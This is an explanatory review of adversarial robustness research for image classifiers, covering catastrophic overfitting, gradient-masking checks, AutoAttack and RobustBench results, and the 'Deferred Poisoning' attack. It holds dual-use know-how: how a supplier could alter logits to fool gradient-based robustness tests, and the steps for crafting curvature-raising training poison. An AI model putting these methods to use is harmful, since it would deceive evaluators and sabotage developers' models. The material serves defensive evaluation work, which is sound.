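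Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found this pattern in a real network. After catastrophic overfitting with a defence budget of 8/255, the network's accuracy was high under FGSM with a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply with a step of 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the model resists particular step sizes rather than the whole range of allowed changes.

Accuracy under FGSM can even rise above clean accuracy. This may be because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the input, so the change may reveal the label. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) similarly explains the collapse as overfitting to a trigger, as in a backdoor attack.

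An early remedy was to start the FGSM step from a random point near the image, which can prevent the collapse but doesn't always. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used random starts to train a Swin Transformer on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. At epoch 57 the model had 52% accuracy under FGSM but only 9.78% under 100-step PGD. With FGSM as the only test, it would have seemed about as resistant as their gradient-penalty model, which scored 54% under 100-step PGD.

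### Newer remedies

Several newer methods try to keep single-step training from collapsing. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) focuses on abnormal adversarial examples, where the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it. Training on these examples distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. Lin's method, AAER, first published in 2023, adds a term to the loss that discourages them.

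SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, changes the length of the step. It compares the slope of the loss before and after a step and estimates where the loss would peak if it followed a quadratic curve:

step = α₀ / (1 − r)

Here r is the slope after the step divided by the slope before it. In the invented example, the slope is 0.3 at the start and −0.3 at t = 8, so r = −1. With the full step of 8 as α₀, the formula gives 8/2 = 4, which is where the loss peaks. SORA fixes α₀ at 0.02, about 5/255, and caps the calculated step length at twice the defence budget. For each colour channel of each pixel, it then draws a random step between zero and that length. Training already produces both gradients, and SORA uses the calculated length on the next batch, so it needs no extra passes.

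The directions of the same two gradients also give an early warning. In one FGSM run, they began to grow less similar at about batch 3,775, some 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

Teymourian and colleagues compared SORA with other single-step methods on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, and ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet. One competitor, N-FGSM, uses random starts with stronger noise. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255:

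| Training method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, robust | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| AAER | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

On ImageNet-100, SORA's advantage over AAER is mostly in clean accuracy. The large difference on PathMNIST depends partly on the settings, because the competing methods used those that had worked best on other datasets in earlier work. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere. Without the adaptive step, SORA's accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%, but on CIFAR-10 SORA used the longest permitted step almost throughout.

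*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces FGSM's sign step with one that changes pixels more where the gradient is larger. Combined with random starts and a penalty on changes in the output, this step reached 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and took 1.42 times as much computation as plain FGSM training. The best single-step method in the comparison, NuAT, reached 50.1%. With an ordinary FGSM step in the same recipe, one of three runs collapsed, though only their random seeds differed. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a method prevents catastrophic overfitting.

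### Gradients that can change while the answers stay the same

Researchers also inspect gradients directly, to see which parts of an image a model relies on or to judge whether it is resistant. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that some of these gradients can be almost anything. A classifier first computes a score zᵢ for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

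pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so the probabilities, loss and accuracy don't change. But the gradient of each logit becomes ∂zᵢ/∂x + ∂g/∂x, and whoever builds the model can choose g freely.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates a small alteration to a network that radically changed the heatmaps calculated from its logits but left its probabilities, and the heatmaps calculated from them, the same.

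Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that logit gradients follow the edges of objects in resistant models but not in ordinary ones. This is useful for honestly trained models, but a supplier could add a function g that makes a fragile model's gradients follow edges too, which weakens any test of resistance that relies on logit gradients.

This trick does not affect the gradient of the loss, because it leaves the loss unchanged. However, a supplier can shrink that gradient by multiplying every logit by 1,000. The model's answers stay the same, but it becomes so confident that the loss gradient almost disappears at most correctly classified images. A small gradient therefore does not establish that a model is resistant, so it still has to be tested with an attack.

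### Checks on an evaluation

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack is failing because of the gradients. The simplest check is to compare FGSM, which takes one step, with PGD, which takes many. PGD can search everywhere FGSM can, so with enough steps it should do at least as much damage. If it does less, it has probably become stuck. Researchers should also keep adding steps until the result stops changing. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues doubled the iterations of most of AutoAttack's components from 100 to 200, the attack's success rate rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

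An attack with a larger budget should do more damage, since it can make every change that a smaller budget allows, and a large enough budget should defeat any classifier. *Keep It Real* (2025) applied this check to defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. With a large budget and 400 PGD steps, every model failed except Hyperprior, whose apparent resistance was probably due to gradient masking. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, an automated version of PGD did not consistently do more damage to one network as the budget grew, which is another sign of masking.

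Attacks that do not use the model's gradients should not beat those that do. One such attack, SPSA, estimates the gradient from the loss at randomly chosen nearby points. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared it with PGD on a range of classifiers, and SPSA was weaker on all but one type, which evidently masked its gradients. Estimating gradients can also fail if the defence rounds its input. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) avoids gradients altogether by using a genetic algorithm. It starts with a set of randomly altered images, favours those closest to producing the chosen wrong label, combines them in pairs and adds small random changes. The attack used only the model's output probabilities and succeeded against ImageNet defences with rounding-like and randomized transformations.

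Adversarial examples made on another model give a similar check. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested their gradient-penalty model on examples made on an adversarially trained network, and its accuracy was 63.6%. Direct PGD lowered it to 54%, as expected if the model's own gradients are useful to an attacker. A model can pass these checks without being resistant, and Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may miss some cases of masking.

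### AutoAttack and attacks adapted to the defence

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, built several of these safeguards into AutoAttack. It has four parts:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the ordinary loss.
- APGD-DLR works the same way but uses a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
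- FAB looks for the smallest change that takes an image across the decision boundary.
- Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients.

The ratio in APGD-DLR divides the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves both gaps unchanged, and multiplying every logit by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. Extreme confidence therefore doesn't flatten this loss, although it does flatten the ordinary one. *Busting the Paper Ballot* used a modified version to overcome the zero gradients in its networks.

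AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy but succeed on partly different images, together they might leave only 50%. Its settings are the same for every model, so developers cannot choose weak ones to make a defence look better.

Because its settings are fixed, AutoAttack also takes no account of how a particular defence works. Someone designs an adaptive attack for a specific defence after the developer has settled it, with full knowledge of how it works. Athalye and colleagues needed to average over the randomness of one defence and replace the derivative of another. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences they studied, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

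Stronger general-purpose attacks than AutoAttack are also possible. Talluri describes one designed for imbalanced gradients, where one part of the loss dominates and misdirects the attack. It was more effective than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside its best known robust accuracy, which a stronger attack can lower.

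## How much resistance does adversarial training give today?

The best CIFAR-10 classifiers are right about 75% of the time when an attacker may change every pixel by up to 8/255. RobustBench, the public leaderboard, also lists an ordinarily trained network with 94.8% accuracy on unaltered images but 0% under attack. Resistance is much weaker on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. Accuracy under attack is higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, but the standard ImageNet test allows pixel changes only half as large.

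| Dataset and budget (L∞) | Network | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | Generated | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | Generated | 82.5% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | Probably none | 78.6% | 59.7% |

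The two WideResNets lead the RobustBench lists for their datasets. The numbers in their names give the depth in layers and the width as a multiple of the basic design. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 leader in 2024, and the list has no later entry. The ViT-L/2 results come from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts an image into small patches and learns how they relate to one another. RobustBench does not list these models, so the figures are the developers' own measurements under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the ViT-L/2 leads the 2024 model by 1.3 points. Wu and colleagues claimed a lead of 3.9 points because they compared their model with an older leader.

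The ImageNet row comes from Ecosyste.ms' copy of the *RobustBench* documentation. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models on the leaderboard use no additional training data.

The leaderboard understates the robustness that developers have achieved on ImageNet with very large amounts of data and computation. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reported 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, much higher than anything on that list, for a network with one billion parameters trained on one billion images. The method, AdvXL, keeps the computation manageable by doing most of the adversarial training in a lightweight first stage, followed by a more intensive one.

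A developer with modest resources should expect less resistance. Gonçalves and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 using ordinary PGD training with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.3% on CIFAR-10 and 21.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 85.0% and 59.3% on clean images.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually compare them with earlier robust models, so a reader cannot tell how accurate the same network would have been after ordinary training. Bunzel compared the 186 robust models on four RobustBench lists with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture, using published accuracies rather than training new models. Where no accuracy had been published for the same architecture, he used a closely related one, which he calls a proxy. About half of the matches are proxies.

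| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean loss of clean accuracy, all matches | Mean loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

The exact matches are the better measure, although there are only ten of them on CIFAR-100, because a proxy can understate the accuracy lost to adversarial training. For example, Bunzel uses the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, with an accuracy of 95.3%, in place of an ordinary WideResNet-70-16. The larger model might well be more accurate, in which case its robust version has lost more than the comparison shows.

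These averages cover models published since 2018, and the loss of clean accuracy has shrunk since then. Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 with a clean accuracy of 87.5%, which is 8.5 points below Bunzel's figure of 96.0% for the same network after ordinary training. Zekai Wang and colleagues (2023) reduced the loss to 3.6 points and also achieved higher robust accuracy. Their loss would be only 2.3 points against RobustBench's own ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10, which scores 94.8%. On CIFAR-100, the 2023 method lowered the same architecture's clean accuracy by 8.2 points.

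The averages also include failed defences. Four of the CIFAR-10 models lost clean accuracy but gained almost no robustness, with robust accuracies below 2%.

The ranges of robust accuracy in Bunzel's figure captions do not fit his own data. The captions give 27% to 64% for the CIFAR-10 models, but his text gives a top score of 75.28%. His list covers the same 98 robust models as the leaderboard, where 17 score above 64% and five below 27%. The ImageNet range, 26% to 64%, is closer. The models in the copied documentation run from 25.3% to 59.7%, while the highest score in Bunzel's text is 62.1%. These top scores differ because he uses accuracy under AutoAttack alone, whereas RobustBench ranks models by their best known robust accuracy. A stronger attack had already lowered the figure for his top ImageNet model to 58.9%.

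Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one can recover some of the lost accuracy. MixedNUTS (Bai et al., 2024) mixes the outputs of the two. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, it has 83.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 41.8% robust accuracy. The leading single network is 0.9 points more robust but 7.9 points less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, where there is less accuracy to recover, MixedNUTS has 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images and 69.7% robust accuracy.

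### What produced the gains

On RobustBench, the original PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.0% on CIFAR-10. The early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues, a WideResNet-34-20 from 2020, reaches 53.4%. The best listed model trained without extra or generated images, from *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* (2024), has the same architecture and scores 58.1%. Four years of work on training methods therefore added fewer than five points without new data. The leading model scores almost 16 points higher than that 2024 model, mostly because of generated images and larger networks.

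The generated images come from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can therefore turn pure noise into a new image in many small steps. A steady supply of new images reduces robust overfitting.

Gowal and colleagues trained three networks of different sizes with 100 million generated images each. Robust accuracy rose with network size, from 58.5% for a PreActResNet-18 to 63.4% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.1% for a WideResNet-70-16. Clean accuracy rose by only 1.4 points from the smallest to the largest.

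Better images helped more than additional ones. Two years later, Zekai Wang and colleagues trained the same WideResNet-70-16 with half as many images, made by a better diffusion model. Robust accuracy rose to 70.7%, and clean accuracy rose from 88.7% to 93.3%. Other parts of the recipe may have changed too, but the number of images cannot explain the improvement.

Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images directly. They trained a ViT-B/2, a smaller transformer, on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs and measured accuracy under 40-step PGD:

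| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The first row probably overstates the benefit, because Wu and colleagues did not stop training early, and training for 1,000 epochs on only the 50,000 real photographs is likely to cause severe robust overfitting. The last two rows are more surprising. A network that never trained on a real photograph did almost as well as the best mixture, although the diffusion model had learned from real ones.

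Longer training and larger networks reinforce each other. After 2,000 epochs, the ViT-B/2 had a robust accuracy of 71.3% under AutoAttack, and the larger ViT-L/2 had 72.2%. Training the ViT-B/2 for 6,000 epochs raised its accuracy to 72.5%. The ViT-L/2 reached 75.0% after 10,000 epochs.

The transformers were also more efficient. At 2,000 epochs, the ViT-B/2 slightly outperformed a WideResNet-70-16 (70.7%) with a third of the parameters and 56% of the arithmetic per image. Wu and colleagues had used a newer optimizer, Lion, instead of the usual stochastic gradient descent, so they checked whether this explained the result. Lion improved a WideResNet-28-10 by only 0.1 points, but the transformer needed it, reaching only 75.1% clean accuracy with stochastic gradient descent.

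### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) predicted how far this approach could go by fitting curves to their experimental results, relating robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to network size and the number and quality of training images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarizes their finding that robust accuracy rises with network size and data but levels off near 90%, partly because some altered images also fool people.

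In the human study described earlier, people's answers didn't match the label on roughly a tenth of the test examples, so a model that answered exactly as people do would score about 90%. Missing the last ten points is therefore little evidence of weakness in the model. But the 15 points between today's best score and 90% reflect errors that people would mostly avoid.

The forecast extrapolated from WideResNets trained with one family of recipes, and a different architecture or training signal could follow a different curve. So far, the transformers are only 1.3 points ahead of the 2024 leader.

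*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) guides a classifier's training with a diffusion model's internal representations, the patterns of activity inside it as it processes an image. Adding these representations to a strong recipe that already used generated images raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the researchers tested the method with between zero and 50 million generated images.

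### Changes outside the budget

The scores in the first table apply to only one kind and size of change. When larger changes are allowed, robust accuracy is lower and can fall abruptly, as it did for the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues.

A high score at 8/255 does not guarantee resistance to many changes that a person would consider minor, because they far exceed the L∞ budget. Slightly shifting or rotating a photograph can move a pixel at the edge of a dark object from 40 to 200 on the 0-to-255 scale, a change twenty times the budget of 8. Brightening the whole image by 20 steps also exceeds the budget. A sticker that covers 5 × 5 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image affects only 2.4% of the pixels but may change them completely.

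Even the L2 and L∞ budgets allow different changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 in total. If these values range from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can change one value by 0.5, about 127/255, which is far outside the L∞ budget. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values equally can move each by only 0.5/√3072 ≈ 0.009, or 2.3/255.

Resistance to one kind of attack carries over to others to some extent. AdvXL trained its models only against L∞ changes, yet they improved on the previous best results for L∞-trained models by about 14 points under L2 attacks and 13 under L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes. Larger networks and more data therefore seem to help against unfamiliar attacks too, at least when those attacks adjust individual pixels.

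The evidence on naturally degraded images is mixed. In a test from the RobustBench documentation, which used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog, the ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole picture, which is very different from the small pixel changes used in training.

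Adversarial training helps on average across a wider set of corruptions that includes blur and noise. The ordinary network scores 73.5%, compared with 82.8% for a network trained against L∞ attacks and 88.2% for one trained against L2 attacks. Both adversarially trained networks are larger and used extra data, which accounts for some of the difference. The best methods designed for corruptions reach 92.8%. None of these tests involves an attacker, who would look for the most damaging version of the fog or blur rather than a typical one.

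### Several kinds of attack at once

A defender rarely knows which kind of change an attacker will choose, so the relevant figure is often the worst result across all of them. Suppose a model's robust accuracy is 70% against one attack, 60% against a second and 20% against a third. The average is 50%, but accuracy is at most 20% against an attacker who can choose any of the three, and it is lower if the first two attacks succeed on any images where the third fails.

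Talluri describes a test of this kind, MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and colleagues (2023) ran nine attacks at 20 strengths each against 16 defended models. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing. This is a severe test because a strong enough attack defeats any classifier. Average results across attacks can improve while the worst case stays this bad, and adding new attacks can change which model ranks first. In Talluri's own tests of leading models, worst-case robust accuracy was 23.5 points below the average.

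A developer can train against several attacks at once, but this takes a lot of computation because each additional attack requires its own search for harmful changes. Attackers can also invent attacks that the training did not include. Dai and colleagues proposed continual robust training in 2025 to handle these new attacks. The developer first trains the model against the known attacks, then fine-tunes it whenever another appears. A penalty on changes in the logits helps the model keep its resistance to the earlier attacks. They tested more than 100 combinations of attacks, all from a set they had chosen in advance. The method can shorten the time during which a new attack works, but it does not guarantee any resistance before the developer has trained the model against that attack.

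Models that handle both images and language face the same difficulty and can fail in more ways. Talluri reviews an analysis of multimodal agents, which look at a screen or a picture and then act. Adversarial changes interfered with how the agents connected words to parts of an image and how they used tools.

### Defences that work without retraining the classifier

Diffusion purification is the best-known alternative to adversarial training for images. The defender adds random noise to each incoming image, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise should mask the attacker's small changes, and the diffusion model should rebuild a typical image of the same object. The defender doesn't have to retrain the classifier, and the method isn't designed around one kind of attack, but it requires running a large generative model for every image.

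Randomness makes such a defence easy to overrate. If an altered image has a 90% chance of getting the right label each time the system purifies it, a single test will usually count the attack as a failure. But an attacker who can submit the image ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success, because the chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A defender can reduce this risk by purifying the image many times and taking the most common label.

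According to Talluri, a 2025 study by Kassis and colleagues found that even these majority votes failed against an attack that computed gradients through the diffusion steps correctly. Such an attack shifts the whole distribution of purified images towards the wrong class, so repeating the purification no longer helps. Talluri recommends at least 50 random draws for any future test. The finding covers images, and nobody has yet run comparable tests on purification for audio or text.

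RobustBench avoids the problem by excluding defences of this sort. It accepts a defence only if its gradients with respect to the input are generally non-zero, it gives the same output every time, and it does not run an optimization for each input. The leaderboard therefore has no purification scores to compare with those of adversarial training. So far, diffusion models have improved resistance more reliably when used to generate training images than when used to filter inputs.

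Other defences modify a network after adversarial training. MeanSparse, by Amini and colleagues (2024), suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. Added to the leading CIFAR-10 model, it appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3%. But an attack that replaced the operation's derivative with a smoother one reduced robust accuracy to 73.1%, slightly lower than without MeanSparse. The same thing happened with another CIFAR-10 network and with the CIFAR-100 leader.

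A3, a new module by Gonçalves and colleagues, shows a milder version of this pattern. They train it together with the rest of the network, and it learns to weaken the internal signals that adversarial changes exploit. On a ResNet-18, it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step PGD by 9.5 points, from 49.1% to 58.7%, but under AutoAttack by only 3.0 points, from 44.3% to 47.3%. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from making PGD less effective, and an attack designed for A3 might reduce the remaining gain.

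Verified training avoids this uncertainty because software can prove that the resulting networks resist attack. The RobustBench list includes a five-layer example from 2020. For 32.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images, a proof shows that no change within 8/255 can make the network misclassify the image. AutoAttack left the network's accuracy at 32.6%, so a stronger attack could lower that figure by at most 0.4 points. But its clean accuracy was only 44.7%, about half that of the best adversarially trained models.

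## Can altered training data leave a model accurate but easier to attack?

Ordinarily trained networks have almost no resistance to attacks at the usual test budget of 8/255, but they do withstand much smaller changes and usually tolerate a little random noise. An attacker who can alter the training images might remove this remaining resistance while leaving clean accuracy largely intact.

He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*, designed an attack to leave a model accurate but easier to attack later. He and colleagues published a revised version at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. The attack aims to keep the model's loss low at each training image but make the loss curve upwards more sharply around that image. The model should then still classify the image correctly, but a smaller change to the image would be enough to cause an error.

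### How curvature brings errors closer

The input gradient gives the slope of the loss at an image, and curvature describes how quickly that slope changes as the image changes. An image has many pixels, so the curvature can differ from one direction to another. The Hessian matrix H describes all of it: the entry in row i and column j is ∂²L/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

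where g is the input gradient. Only L(x) matters for an unaltered image. The slope term, g·δ, grows in proportion to the size of the change, while the curvature term grows with its square.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used this approximation to bound the smallest change, in L2 distance, that makes a two-class model wrong. If the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature, the upper and lower bounds coincide and the smallest change has size

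r = (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, ν is the greatest curvature in any direction, and c is how far the loss must rise before the model makes an error.

Suppose the loss at an image is 0.09 and the gradient there has length 1. A two-class model misclassifies the image once the loss passes about 0.69, so the loss must rise by c = 0.6. The attacker needs a change of size 0.6 if there is no curvature, 0.24 if ν = 12.5, and 0.1 if ν = 100. The loss and gradient at the original image are the same in all three cases, so measuring clean accuracy or the size of the gradient would not reveal the difference.

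Curvature also makes a model more sensitive to random noise. The slope term averages out to zero, because noise is as likely to point down the slope as up it. If the noise in each input value is independent with variance s², the curvature term raises the average loss by ½s² times the sum of the diagonal entries of H.

Adversarial training reduces curvature. To test whether this reduction itself makes a model more resistant, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks without adversarial examples, using a penalty called CURE. It penalizes the difference between the gradient at an image and the gradient a short distance away. CURE raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255 from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% after adversarial training. Stronger attacks would probably lower both figures, but the result suggests that curvature has a large effect on resistance.

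### Making the poison

He and colleagues try to push training the other way. Their attacker can alter the whole training set but doesn't know the victim's network or interfere with its training. She makes the poison on a substitute network by repeating two steps:

1. Train the substitute on the original and altered images together, so that its loss is low on both.
2. Hold its weights fixed and adjust the alterations, within the poison budget, to lower the loss on the altered images and raise the curvature there.

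The labels stay the same. In the second step, the attacker minimizes L − tr(HᵀH), with both terms computed at the altered image. tr(HᵀH) is the sum of the squared entries of H, so it is large when the loss curves strongly in at least some directions.

Computing the full Hessian takes about 8 seconds for CIFAR-10 images. He and colleagues replace it with its product with a single unit vector, which takes about 0.008 seconds and gives a lower bound on the same quantity. This faster version does slightly less damage, but it can poison all of CIFAR-10 in about four hours and TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, in about 30 hours.

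This procedure does not guarantee that the victim's network will have a sharply curved loss, because the curvature term changes only the images and is never used to update the weights. He and colleagues therefore rely on experiments to show that new networks become more fragile. In one illustration, they added random noise to a single image 1,000 times. The loss mostly rose by between 0 and 2 for a network trained on clean data, while the increases ranged from 0 to 8 for one trained on poisoned data.

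It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from curvature. The VGG and ResNet networks in these experiments normally use ReLU units, which make the logits linear within each small region, so an exact Hessian measures only the curvature that the softmax adds. That curvature depends on how steeply the logits change and how unsure the model is, so the poison may work partly by making the logits steeper. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoided this limitation of the exact Hessian by comparing gradients at points some distance apart.

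### What happened to the trained networks

He and colleagues made the poison on a VGG-16, an older image network, and then trained several architectures on it with a poison budget of 3/255. They measured resistance with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it until the label changes. DeepFool looks for a small successful change instead of using a fixed budget. The table gives the average size of that change in L2 distance, relative to the size of the image:

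| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, clean data | Clean accuracy, poisoned data | DeepFool change, clean data | DeepFool change, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 72% | 72% | 0.28% | 0.09% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 73% | 72% | 0.23% | 0.07% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 89% | 75% | 1.19% | 0.32% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81% | 76% | 1.24% | 0.39% |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 95% | 88% | 5.39% | 1.10% |
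| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94% | 89% | 2.57% | 1.24% |

The training-data attack came closest to its goal on the TinyImageNet networks. Their clean accuracy barely changed, but an attacker using DeepFool needed a change only about a third as large. The size of the effect depends on which attack is used on the trained model, though. For the TinyImageNet ResNet-18, the smallest successful PGD change fell only from 0.50% to 0.42%.

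He and colleagues also measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a fixed test budget of 1/255. For VGG-16, accuracy under PGD was 71% after training on clean data and 21% after training on poisoned data. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of this gap, because the network trained on clean data kept about 80% of its correct answers under attack (71 of 89 percentage points), while the poisoned one kept 28% (21 of 75). Poisoning affected ResNet-18 less, lowering its accuracy under PGD from 65% to 32%.

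The poisoned networks also handled random noise worse than the clean ones. Gaussian noise lowered the clean VGG-16's accuracy by 9 points, from 89% to 80%, but lowered the poisoned network's by 30, from 75% to 45%. The difference was much smaller for a ResNet-50 with Poisson noise, which imitates dim light. The clean network lost 17 points and the poisoned one lost 23.

### Is the attack stealthy?

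On TinyImageNet, a developer would have little reason to suspect poisoning. On CIFAR-10, the fall in accuracy from 89% to 75% is large enough to notice for someone who knows what VGG-16 normally achieves. A developer who has only the poisoned data has no clean run for comparison, but could use published results for standard datasets and networks as a rough guide.

Even the models trained on clean data had unusually low accuracy. The ResNet-18 reached only 81% on CIFAR-10, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached 94.9% with the same architecture. The larger ResNet-50 did worse than the ResNet-18, at 78%. The experiments therefore don't show how much accuracy a well-trained network would lose if its training data were poisoned.

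Raising the poison budget from 3/255 to 8/255 did not help the attacker much in He and colleagues' tests. The VGG-16's clean accuracy fell further, to 67%, and its accuracy under PGD rose slightly, from 21% to 28%. Poisoning fewer images hid the attack better. With 60% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, VGG-16 had a clean accuracy of 86%, only three points below normal, and the smallest DeepFool change was 0.65% instead of 1.19%. With 40% poisoned, the figures were 87% and 0.73%. At 20%, the smallest successful FGSM and PGD changes were larger than for the clean network, and the DeepFool change was only slightly smaller. An attacker would therefore need to alter a large part of the training set.

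### How reliable are the measurements?

He and colleagues found that PGD did less damage than FGSM at the fixed budget of 1/255, which is a sign of a weak test. The clean VGG-16 kept 71% accuracy under PGD and 65% under FGSM, while the poisoned one kept 21% and 14%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the opposite on an ordinary ResNet-18 at 4/255, where accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. He and colleagues probably used too few PGD steps or a poor step size, since PGD succeeded with smaller changes than FGSM when they let the size vary. They did not use AutoAttack.

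A weak attack could exaggerate the difference between the two networks. If the clean network is more confident, its loss gradient may vanish, and PGD may then miss errors in it that would be found in the poisoned network. But DeepFool follows the gradients of the class scores, which do not vanish in this way, and the random noise test uses no gradients. The poisoned network also did worse on both of these tests. The evidence that the poison made these networks more fragile is therefore fairly good, but the exact loss of robust accuracy is uncertain.

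At 8/255 the difference would probably disappear, because an ordinary network already misclassifies almost every attacked image. The poison matters mainly when an attacker can make only very small changes, or when the developer relies on the network's tolerance of noise.

### Defences against the curvature poison

He and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images in several ways. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights around which the loss is flat. In the table, "smoothing" means training for randomized smoothing, which is explained below.

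| Training data and method | Clean accuracy | Smallest PGD change | Smallest DeepFool change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, ordinary training | 81% | 1.01% | 1.24% |
| Poisoned, ordinary training | 76% | 0.57% | 0.39% |
| Poisoned, SAM | 79% | 0.57% | 0.41% |
| Poisoned, PGD adversarial training | 79% | 0.78% | 0.79% |
| Poisoned, smoothing | 75% | 0.80% | 0.92% |
| Poisoned, TRADES | 78% | 0.82% | 0.85% |
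| Poisoned, curvature-lowering training | 71% | 1.31% | 1.54% |

SAM made little difference, probably because it flattens the loss with respect to the weights, whereas the poison acts on the loss with respect to the input. Compressing the images as JPEGs helped somewhat, raising the smallest change DeepFool needed to alter the model's prediction from 0.39% to 0.60%, but converting them to greyscale lowered it to 0.35%.

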